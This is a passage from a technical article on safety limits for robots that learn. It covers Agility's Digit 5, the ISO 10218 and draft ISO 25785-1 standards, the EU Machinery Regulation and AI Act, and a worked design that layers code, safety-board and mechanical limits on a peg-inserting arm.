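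Agility then added a safety controller to the robot, a small industrial computer that can intervene if the main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision. It also added a category 1 stop, which works when communication fails. heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* lists the controller's safety functions as PL d, the same level as on the Universal Robots arms. A customer can't tell from that rating how often Digit will fall during a stop, because staying upright also depends on its legs and balancing software.

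Agility didn't consider this enough to protect people nearby, so its deployed robots still work behind barriers. Co-founder Jonathan Hurst explains in Stacker's *Before AI robots enter your home, they're learning to work in warehouses* that the robots balance all the time, so they could fall.

### Digit 5 and working without a barrier

On 15 September 2026, Agility Robotics announced Digit 5, a robot meant to work near people without barriers (*Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*, 2026). It weighs 129 kg and is about 1.81 m tall, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). It combines human detection, lights and sounds, and an independent safety controller. Depending on the situation, it is designed to avoid a person, stop or sit down. Because the robot is so heavy, sitting down before the power goes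 off would remove about 630 joules from a possible fall if it lowers the centre of mass by half a metre.

Hurst told MoveTheNeedle.news that the robot makes safety decisions onboard and that its safety controller can act without a cloud connection. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) calls the mechanism "software-based". Both can be true, since a safety controller can run software and still be separate from the program it supervises.

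Human detection will run on NVIDIA's IGX Thor computer. Its main chip contains a group of safety processors with their own power supply and clocks, and NVIDIA adds a separate safety microcontroller to the circuit board. These processors could keep working after the main AI program crashes. They can't make the robot stop for a person the detection program misses unless another sensor detects that person. Agility plans to measure how often its AI models fail and to monitor them after deployment, because their performance may drift.

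Agility defines "cooperative safety" as sharing a space with people at a safe distance, without relying on barriers. For a balancing robot, that distance can be large. If Digit 5 takes two seconds to sit, a person walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers 3 m before it is down. Adding 1.8 m for a possible fall gives 4.8 m, not counting any delay in detecting the person. In a narrow aisle, the robot might have to sit down every time someone walks past, and would then lose much of the time that removing the barriers was supposed to save.

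Agility is also adding protection outside the robot. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports that Agility's partner FORT Robotics will supply a handheld stop control and systems that extend detection beyond Digit's own sensors, which could detect a person approaching around a corner. But the earlier falls are a reason to keep the stopping sequence on the robot, so that a lost radio signal doesn't cut power to its legs.

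Digit 5 isn't on sale yet. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Launches Digit 5*, gives mid-2027 for early access and late 2027 for wider availability. Working safely near people is still a development goal. NVIDIA's inspection lab is examining Digit's safety software and AI components, and an outside certifier must then approve the complete system.

### The draft standard for balancing robots

There is no finished international safety standard for robots like Digit. According to ISO's proposal for one, the standards for industrial arms don't cover the risks of mobility, and the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots. Agility proposed the new standard, ISO 25785-1, and is helping to write it.

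ISO's planned standard for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots was a working draft in June 2025, according to *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, a page from ISS, Serbia's standards institute. ISO's page of the same title now lists it as a committee draft at stage 30.20, so the committee's members are reviewing it. It still needs a wider vote and final approval. A parallel European project began in January 2026, according to DIN, Germany's standards institute. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that China has a draft plan to write its own standards by 2028, including some on safety.

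The draft standard ISO 25785-1 covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. A planned second part will cover how companies install and use them. The draft applies only to industrial workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and it excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under a person's remote control. REK is developing fighting robots that people pilot with virtual-reality headsets, so the standard probably wouldn't apply to them.

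## What robot standards and EU law accept as a safety limit

Robot standards and EU law require a named safety function whose reliability the manufacturer can demonstrate, but they don't prescribe which layer or chip enforces the limit. In the February 2025 edition of ISO 10218, ISO's main industrial-robot standard, Part 1 covers the robot itself and has separate clauses for mechanical, electro-mechanical and software-based ways to limit motion (ISO, 2025). Software can therefore enforce a safety limit if it is reliable enough.

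The current limit in a low-cost motor drive may have the same effect on the motor as the certified torque limit in an industrial drive, but only the certified limit counts as a safety function.

### Why a policy wrapper rarely qualifies

A wrapper on a lab workstation lacks most of the evidence needed for a Performance Level. It usually has one channel and relies on an operating system and libraries that nobody has assessed for safety use. Even if it works for years, its developers have no failure rate to put in a risk assessment.

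Demonstrating a low dangerous failure rate by testing alone is slow. If a system runs for T hours without a dangerous failure, its failure rate is below about 3/T with 95% confidence, assuming the rate is constant. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the highest rate PL d allows, therefore takes 3 million hours. That is 342 years for one robot, or about four months for 1,000 robots, and a change to the code could invalidate the result.

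The lack of evidence affects how integrators measure contact forces. For these measurements, DGUV requires the robot to have a way to switch off limits that aren't safety functions. Otherwise the integrator has to assume the worst case. If a wrapper caps the hand at 0.25 m/s but the certified limit is 1 m/s, the integrator has to measure at 1 m/s, where the arm has 16 times the kinetic energy.

### Safety functions and robot classes in ISO 10218-1

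The safety functions in ISO 10218-1 include emergency and protective stops, speed and standstill monitoring, limits on stopping time and distance, and protection against an unexpected restart. For work close to people, the standard adds hand-guided control, which lets a person lead the arm; speed and separation monitoring, which keeps a safe distance; and power and force limiting, which keeps any contact from causing injury. Either the robot or an external protective device can provide the safety functions for such work.

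According to *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025), the 2011 edition required PL d with a Category 3 structure. The new edition also accepts PL d without Category 3 if the function has fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 258 years. Below that rate, a manufacturer can use a single channel with regular automatic tests.

These requirements apply to Class II robots. Weaker robots can qualify for Class I, which has a lower requirement.

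| | Class I | Class II |
|---|---|---|
| Moving mass | 10 kg or less | Any robot that exceeds one or more Class I limits |
| Maximum tool speed | 250 mm/s or less | |
| Maximum force | 50 N or less | |
| Minimum reliability of safety functions | PL b | PL d |

A Class I robot has to meet all three limits through its physical capability alone, without help from its control software or safety functions. The location of a limit does matter here, because even a very reliable software speed cap can't qualify a robot for Class I and its lower requirement. The difference is large, since the weak end of PL b allows one dangerous failure in about 11 years.

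The 50-newton threshold comes from pain research at the University of Mainz. Ferraro and colleagues report that this force is below the onset of pain for every part of the body studied. On a contact area of 0.5 cm², it produces a pressure of 100 newtons per square centimetre, which is also below the pain thresholds. But they found that the standard gives the minimum test area as 0.5 cm² in one place and 1 cm² in another, and the larger area would halve the pressure. They cite the final drafts, so the published text may be clearer.

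Few of the arms that labs use for learning are likely to qualify as Class I. The 18-gram Dynamixel servo described earlier turns at nearly 11 radians per second without a load, so the end of any link longer than 2.3 cm could exceed 250 mm/s. A higher gear ratio would reduce the speed but increase the force by the same factor. A single joint with a maximum speed of 250 mm/s and a maximum force of 50 N, the two Class I limits, could deliver only about 3 watts, because a simple electric motor delivers its greatest power at half its maximum speed and half its maximum force. IBF Solutions, which sells machine-safety software, expects the vast majority of industrial robots to be in Class II.

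### What happened to the contact limits in ISO/TS 15066

ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, covered robots that share a workspace with people, including how much force and pressure a contact may put on each part of the body. ISO has moved most of the specification's requirements into ISO 10218-2, which covers complete robot applications. The term "collaborative robot" no longer appears in ISO 10218-1, because only an application can be validated as collaborative. The integrator therefore has to check contact for the whole application, including the tool, the workpiece and the surroundings.

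Setting a force limit on the arm isn't enough, because the contact force can exceed that limit before the arm reacts. In DGUV's test method, a spring with a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre represents a hand. If an arm continues at 0.25 m/s for 20 milliseconds before reacting, it compresses the spring by 5 mm and the force reaches 375 newtons, even if the arm's force threshold is much lower. The application fails the test if either the force or the pressure is too high. DGUV recommends monitoring the arm's position as well as the force and speed monitoring described earlier.

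Learned policies make these measurements harder. DGUV lets an integrator limit measurements to a few selected contacts if the robot's paths are well planned, and recommends new measurements after a program change. A learned policy may not follow a planned path, and retraining changes the program. An integrator could instead measure the worst contact that the certified limits allow anywhere in the permitted space. The results would also cover later versions of the policy, as long as the tool, workpiece and surroundings stayed the same. However, the certified limits might have to be so low that they slow all the robot's work.

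### Safety functions in a motor drive

IEC 61800-5-2 defines safety functions for motor drives. Safe torque off (STO) stops the drive from supplying power that could produce torque, as in a category 0 stop. Safely limited speed (SLS) keeps the motor below a set speed, and safely limited torque (SLT) keeps it below a set torque. The names describe only what the functions do, so a buyer also has to check the particular drive's reliability rating.

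Each function acts on one motor, which makes it hard to limit the motion of the hand. Suppose two joints with parallel axes are 0.7 m and 0.4 m from the hand, and both can move it in the same direction. If both joints have the same speed limit, that limit must be about 0.23 radians per second to keep the hand below 0.25 m/s. The hand then reaches only 0.16 m/s when the farther joint moves alone. A safety controller that reads both joints could allow the full 0.25 m/s whether one joint moves or both do.

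EU law requires manufacturers to prevent a stopped part from drifting or to ensure the drift presents no risk, so safe torque off may not be enough for a raised arm without brakes.

### The Machinery Regulation from January 2027

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027, a date corrected from 14 January. According to IBF Solutions, industry representatives asked to delay some of the control-system requirements until 11 December 2027. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, which lists changes up to July 2026, includes no such delay.

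ISO standards are voluntary, but if the EU has officially listed one as "harmonised", authorities presume that a product built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. In April 2026, the Commission was still preparing its first list of these standards under the new Regulation, according to draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026).

The Regulation's definition of a safety component includes software. The Regulation doesn't specify which layer must enforce a limit, but it does require manufacturers to reduce risk in a set order. They must first make the design itself safer, then add protective measures for the remaining risks, and finally warn users about any risks still left. For example, a manufacturer should consider a lighter arm before relying on a speed monitor, and it can't replace a feasible speed monitor with a warning in the manual.

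The Regulation also requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. On the SO-101, the learning code can rewrite the gripper's torque limit. A commercial robot built that way would have difficulty complying if people's safety depended on that limit.

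Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" must also stay within their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them at any time. Their software-based safety systems must record data on safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year.

### Safety components that use machine learning

According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must assess six categories of product. Two of these are safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning, and machines with such systems built in. For these machines, the compulsory assessment covers only the built-in system, not the whole machine.

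A conventional laser scanner that detects people is on a less strict list. Its manufacturer can assess it without an outside body if the manufacturer follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. A learned policy that only moves the arm is on neither list if conventional safety functions provide the protection. Manufacturers therefore have a legal reason, as well as a technical one, to keep machine learning out of their safety functions.

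The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a network that stops learning before it is sold. Intertek (2025), a company that sells product assessments, argues that it does, because the network's behaviour still comes from training. The reasons for stricter treatment support this reading, because they include missing standards and uncertain risk assessment methods, which can both apply to a fixed network.

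The narrower reading, that not every trained network is "self-evolving", seems more natural. If every trained network counted, the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) could have used just the term "machine learning". Its recitals, which explain the purpose of the law, also describe machines that can learn to perform new actions. However, a manufacturer that relies on this reading risks skipping a compulsory assessment.

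Official guidance may settle the question. IBF Solutions reports that the Commission planned to publish its guide to the Regulation in the fourth quarter of 2026, and that the guide's drafting groups are working on AI, among other topics. *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets* (2026), from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, also lists a shared recommendation that the outside assessors have prepared on the two machine-learning categories.

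### How the AI Act applies after the July 2026 changes

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have placed its own requirements on high-risk AI in machinery. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) stopped most of the Act's requirements from applying directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers should then, in principle, need only one conformity assessment instead of two, according to EUROGIP, a French occupational safety organisation.

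The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy and monitoring after sale. If the Commission uses all its available time, the Machinery Regulation will apply for about 18 months without the new requirements. Learned safety components will still need outside assessment from January 2027. Until AI standards exist for machinery, manufacturers can use harmonised standards written for the AI Act to show that they meet the new requirements.

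The amendment also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software meant only for automation, convenience or better performance has no safety function, so the definition seems to exclude an ordinary robot policy.

But the definition also includes components whose failure endangers people. A policy that could swing a robot arm into someone might qualify, even though its purpose is automation. The manufacturer would have a stronger case against that classification if independent limits kept a bad command from causing injury. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, advise manufacturers to assess and document whether each AI function is a safety component.

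### Research robots and complete applications

The Machinery Regulation exempts machines designed specifically for research and for temporary use in laboratories. This doesn't necessarily cover every robot in a lab, since a standard factory arm wasn't designed for research and a permanent test station may not count as temporary use.

Without the exemption, a lab can have a manufacturer's duties even if it sells nothing, because the Regulation's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who builds a machine for their own use. A lab that combines an arm, a gripper and a policy into a working machine could meet this definition. Changing the software on an existing machine can also require a new conformity assessment if the original manufacturer didn't plan for the change and it creates or increases a risk that requires significant new protection.

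The arm's certification covers only part of the finished machine. Ferraro and colleagues describe a protective stop that needs both the arm and the gripper to work. If the arm's part is PL b and the gripper's is PL c, and the exact failure rates are unknown, the whole function can reach only PL b. An integrator who needs PL d has to improve the weaker part or add a separate safety function outside the robot.

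ISO 10218 might not apply to robots outside factories. The scope of Part 1 (ISO, 2025) excludes medical, service and consumer robots, and the separate standard for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1, is still a draft.

### Could learned perception become a safety function?

The case for learned perception is that conventional sensors provide too little information. A light curtain detects that something has crossed a line, but it can't distinguish a hand from a box. A robot that works among people without barriers may need to recognise a person from any angle, even when shelves hide part of their body. Agility's plans for Digit 5 depend on this kind of detection. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that recent work on physical safety emphasises using perception to avoid collisions, and that safety standards lag behind the technology.

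Performance Levels don't suit neural networks that detect people well, because they measure how often faults make a safety function fail. A network can miss a crouching person even when all its hardware and code are working as designed. An assessor would also need to know how often the network misses people in the conditions where the robot will work.

The required accuracy could be very high. Suppose people approach a robot 20 times an hour and every missed detection is dangerous. Keeping dangerous misses below 10⁻⁶ per hour would allow at most one miss in 20 million approaches. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 60 million test approaches without a miss.

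A second sensor could make the task easier. If that sensor missed one person in 1,000 and its misses were unrelated to the network's, the network could be allowed to miss up to one person in 20,000. About 60,000 test approaches without a miss would then be enough. But darkness or dust could affect both sensors at once, so the assessor would have to test them together in those conditions.

A manufacturer can avoid much of this burden by letting the network only tighten limits. For example, a certified controller could cap the hand's speed at 0.25 m/s, and the network could lower the cap to 0.1 m/s when it detects someone. If the network missed a person, the certified cap would still apply. This works only if 0.25 m/s is safe enough without the network.

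NVIDIA's forklift system, by contrast, relaxes the forklift's limits when its cameras detect nobody in the loading area. If the cameras miss someone, the system could remove protection that would otherwise have worked, so the detection has to be reliable enough for a safety function.

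## A worked design: assigning each limit for an arm that learns

*AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes a fleet of Google DeepMind robots that collected training data in four office buildings over seven months. A language model proposed tasks under rules in its prompt, such as not touching sharp objects or lifting anything heavier than a book. A second pass through the model filtered out unsuitable tasks. Below the model, a robot paused when the force on its joints exceeded a threshold, and people could disengage any robot with a physical stop button. At least one person had to keep all the robots in sight unless barriers closed off the workspace.

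Ahn and colleagues expected a small percentage of unsafe tasks to pass the filter, so staff also removed dangerous objects from the rooms. The force threshold worked whatever the model proposed, but it was the same for a knife as for a sponge. A supervisor could tell them apart, but each supervisor watched three to five mobile robots at once. If a supervisor takes two seconds to notice a problem and press the button, a robot hand moving at 0.5 m/s travels a metre in that time.

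Google DeepMind's later reports also put the physical limits below the learned model. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), which describes a model that turns images and instructions into robot actions, assigns workspace bounds and contact forces to the lowest levels of control. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) also tests whether a model obeys a payload limit stated in its instructions, 10 kg per arm. Like AutoRT's rule about books, this limit works only if the model judges an object's weight correctly.

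Google DeepMind's advice to users has become more specific. The *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card*, for the first version of a model that runs on the robot, recommends "safety-critical low-level controllers" for motion and force. *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) lists functional safety mechanisms separately from those controllers.

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that a related model can stop a robot when someone comes too close. But Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tells users not to rely on that model for safety-critical work, and the company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that stopping for people is not a guaranteed safety-rated function.

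### Three limits for each quantity

None of these documents gives thresholds or the gaps between them, so this section uses a hypothetical arm to show how a lab could choose them. The arm learns by trial and error to push pegs into holes on a table. It reaches 0.6 m and has an effective mass of 2 kg at the hand. The policy runs at 10 Hz on a workstation, which also runs the 1,000 Hz control loop. A separate safety board has its own angle sensor on every joint and a force sensor at the wrist. It can cut the motor power, and springs then close the brakes. No part of this design has a Performance Level, so people stay out of reach while the motors have power.

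A shaping limit in the code changes the command so the arm can keep working. A stopping limit on the board stops the arm. If both fail, a mechanical limit still restricts what the arm can do.

| Quantity | Shaping limit in the code | Stopping limit on the board | Mechanical ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact force | 15 N | 25 N for 20 ms | 60 N sideways, 0.5 m from the base axis |
| Hand speed | 0.25 m/s | 0.35 m/s | About 1 m/s |
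| Workspace | Edge of a box | 2 cm outside the box | Padded walls 9 cm outside the box |
| Lost communication | Slow to a halt when the policy is silent for 150 ms | Stop after 20 ms without a message or 300 ms without a new policy step | Brakes that close without power |

The code should act first, because its response costs the least. The stopping limit therefore has to satisfy

L_stop > L_shape + e + rt

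where e is the sensor error, r is how fast the quantity can change, and t is the time the code needs to react. The gap between the stopping limit and the mechanical ceiling follows the same rule, with the board's reaction time.

Škerlj and Haddadin (2026), in *Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, tested this kind of nesting on a Franka arm. Their reflex triggered 0.2 radian before each joint's hardware limit. The joints took about 0.08 radian to stop, so about 0.12 radian remained, and no trial reached the hardware limit. If the reflex had triggered only 0.05 radian before the limit, the arm would have reached it.

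### Choosing the numbers

The code limits contact force with the bound described earlier on the gap between target and measured position. A stiffness of 1,000 N/m and a gap of 1.5 cm give 15 newtons. If the force sensor can be wrong by 5 newtons, the board may read 20 during normal work, so a threshold of 25 leaves a margin of 5. If a bug removes the bound and the target moves into the table at 0.25 m/s, the force rises by 250 newtons per second. The true force may already be 30 newtons when the board first reads 25. If the board then takes 30 milliseconds to confirm the reading and cut the power, the force rises by another 7.5 newtons to 37.5, which is still below the ceiling.

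Lower force thresholds leave less room for error. *Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* (2025) describes a learning arm that stops when the external force exceeds 5 newtons. An unrecorded half-kilogram load would account for nearly all of that force. A certified limit may be too high to replace such a threshold. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives 120 newtons for the second most restrictive preset on a UR10e, which is 24 times the 5-newton threshold.

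Shaping can also let the arm give way under a load. In *Barrier functions enable safety-conscious force-feedback control* (2022), a robot supported a load of 20 newtons but moved when the load reached the robot's limit of 25 newtons.

None of these force limits controls the first impact. If the hand hits something with a stiffness of k, the peak force is roughly

F = v√(km)

At 0.25 m/s, against the 75 newtons per millimetre of DGUV's test spring, this gives a peak of 97 newtons. The peak exceeds the 60-newton ceiling because that ceiling limits only the motors' push. Škerlj and Haddadin likewise measured peaks well above their 15-newton threshold, and their arm took 0.12 seconds on average to relieve the force. The contact lasts about 16 milliseconds, and the board ignores peaks shorter than 20 milliseconds because otherwise it would stop the arm at nearly every firm touch. The code therefore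 has to reduce the impact by slowing the arm near the fixture. At 0.05 m/s, the peak is 19 newtons.

For speed, a sensor error of 0.03 m/s and a normal acceleration of 4 m/s² over 10 milliseconds require a gap of 0.07 m/s, and the design allows 0.10 m/s. A fault that applies the full 60 newtons accelerates the hand at 30 m/s², adding 0.3 m/s in the 10 milliseconds the board takes to cut the power. The hand can therefore reach 0.68 m/s, almost twice the 0.38 m/s threshold. Halving the reaction time would reduce that peak more than lowering the threshold to 0.33 m/s.

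The workspace margin must cover this worst case. After crossing the board's boundary, the hand travels about 0.5 cm before the power goes off and 4.6 cm while braking at 5 m/s². Adding 0.5 cm for sensor error gives 5.6 cm, and the design allows 7 cm between the boundary and the wall. At 2 m/s², the rate in the Soma cube study, braking alone would take 11.6 cm.

If the walls enclose a square 60 cm wide, these margins leave the policy a central square 42 cm wide, or about half the area. Slower movement would allow smaller margins but lengthen every trial.

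*Hectospec, the MMT's 300 Optical Fiber-Fed Spectrograph* describes similar nested limits on a telescope instrument in which two robots position optical fibres. During paired moves, the robots stay at least 150 mm apart. Limit switches detect a closer approach or excessive travel, and energy-absorbing bumpers then slow the robots without electronics or software.

To detect lost communication, every message to the board includes a count of the policy's completed steps. If the policy freezes while the control loop keeps sending messages, the count stops rising. The code detects this after 150 milliseconds and takes another 100 to halt the arm, which leaves 50 milliseconds of the board's 300-millisecond limit for timing errors.

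### Which layer catches which fault

| Fault | Code | Safety board | Mechanics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy sets a target inside the table | Holds the force at 15 N | Stops the arm if the code fails | Cap the push |
| Policy freezes | Halts the arm | Stops the arm if the code fails | No protection until power is off |
| Workstation crashes | No protection | Stops the arm | Brakes hold the arm |
| Bug changes the torque after the code's last check | No protection | Stops the arm at a force, speed or workspace limit | Cap force and speed |
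| Stiffness is three times too high | Allows 45 N | Stops the arm | Cap the push |
| Force sensor sticks at zero | Still holds the force at 15 N | No force protection | Cap the push |
| Both layers have the same wrong tool length | No workspace protection | No workspace protection | Walls stop the tool |
| Safety board freezes | Shaping limits still work | A relay cuts power when the board's pulses end | Brakes hold the arm |
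| Brakes wear out | No protection after a stop | No protection after a stop | Arm sinks |
| Arm slowly pushes a blade into a cable | No protection | No protection | No protection |

The blade can do harm while staying within every limit on force, speed and position. The lab can prevent this only through task rules or by keeping blades off the table, and AutoRT's operators did both.

The wrong tool length defeats two layers because they share a setting. In *Physical Agentic AI* (2026), the planner's rules and the checks on its actions come from one specification, which keeps them consistent but means that a mistake in it affects both. For this arm, one person could enter the code's limits and another could measure the tool and enter the board's limits. At startup, the program would compare the two sets and exit if a shaping limit exceeded the corresponding stopping limit. That check would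 catch a misplaced decimal point in the code's speed limit.

A shared sensor creates the same problem, so the code's force bound uses joint angles while the board uses the wrist sensor. Standard Bots' robot arms similarly detect collisions from both motor current and an accelerometer in each joint.

### Testing one layer at a time

A test with every layer working can pass even if the board doesn't work, because the code may correct the fault before the board has to act. The tester should inject each fault with all layers on, then with the code's limits off, and then with the board bypassed, and compare each result with the table. The tester must inject some faults after the code's last check, where RAVEN II's protection failed. Ten faults in three configurations, with ten repeats each, take at most 300 trials, or five hours at one minute per trial.

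The first trials should run at low power, but the arm may then be unable to reach the limits being tested. At a third of its normal torque, it can push sideways with only 20 newtons, so it can't trigger the 25-newton stop. The tester can pull on the wrist with a spring scale instead. To test the speed limit, the tester can temporarily lower the board's threshold to 0.1 m/s. The final trials need normal thresholds and full power, with foam on the table and everyone out of reach.

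The moment of the stop also matters. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) recommends choosing random moments to withdraw a robot's permission to act, then comparing its behaviour with an approved plan. If stopping causes trouble during only 5% of the movement, ten random stops have about a 60% chance of all missing that part, and sixty stops have about a 5% chance.

### What stops and clipping do to the training data

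Suppose the board stops the arm once every 50 attempts, each attempt takes 20 seconds, and a restart takes a person five minutes. The arm is then stopped for 23% of the time. Someone supervising four arms would spend over 90% of their time on restarts, and with five arms they couldn't keep up.

The arm must stop far less often when it works unattended. An eight-hour night allows 1,440 attempts. To finish nine nights out of ten without a stop, the arm can trigger the board only about once in 14,000 attempts. As on the Stretch, raising the thresholds would reduce the stops but weaken the protection, so the lab should first find out why the code let the arm reach them.

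The learning program also has to treat a stop as a result of the policy's action. If it deletes stopped attempts, the policy never learns to avoid stops. If it treats a stop like an ordinary time limit, many learning methods will wrongly add the estimated reward from continuing. A stop should end the attempt with no future reward and perhaps a small penalty. If the penalty is too large, the policy may learn to avoid touching the peg at all.

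Clipping keeps the arm working but can make the log misleading. Suppose the policy commands a 10 cm step and the code shortens it to 2.5 cm, the most that a 0.25 m/s limit allows at 10 Hz. If the log stores only the command, a model trained on it learns that a 10 cm command moves the arm 2.5 cm. Training also doesn't push the policy toward smaller commands, since every step above 2.5 cm has the same effect. On an arm without the clip, the same 10 cm command would require a speed of 1 m/s.

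The log should therefore store the commanded action, the executed action and the limit that changed it. A model that predicts the arm's movement can then learn from the executed action. Some reinforcement-learning methods need the original command, because they adjust the probability of the action the policy chose. In either case, the lab can subtract a small amount from the reward in proportion to the difference:

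r′ = r − c‖a_commanded − a_executed‖

This gives the policy a reason to stay within the limits without ending the attempt.

### The exit state and who may restart the arm

When the code halts the arm, the motors hold it in place and the 15-newton bound still applies. When the board stops it, the motors lose power and the brakes close. Locked brakes could trap a person's hand, so these slip when the force at the robot's hand reaches 30 newtons. If the arm's weight is equivalent to 15 newtons at that point, the brakes can hold twice that weight, and a person can lift the arm with 45 newtons, which is enough to overcome both the brakes and the weight.

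Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop & Recovery* describes damping the joints instead, but on this table a sinking arm could bend a half-inserted peg.

| What happened | Who may restart the arm | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Code halted the arm | The program, up to three times an hour | The policy sends new actions again |
| Board stopped the arm | A trained person, with a button wired to the board | The person reads the log, checks the table and frees any jammed part |
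| Arm hit a wall, or a brake failed to hold | The engineer responsible for the arm | The engineer inspects the arm and repeats the layer tests |

After a board stop, the first movement should back the peg out at 0.05 m/s while the person watches. The University of Illinois tells users of its robotics lab to take extra care when recovering from a collision.

Easier restarts would save time, but they can set the arm moving while someone is in danger. In Škerlj and Haddadin's system, pushing on the arm with more than 10 newtons starts the recovery procedure, and a person trying to free a trapped hand might push that hard. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes by itself once the area is clear. If the model lost sight of someone crouching behind the table, the robot could start moving again beside them.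 Standard Bots classes its automatic-reset settings as safety-critical. On the peg-inserting arm, the program has no command that resets the board, so if the board stops the arm at two in the morning, the arm stays still until someone arrives.
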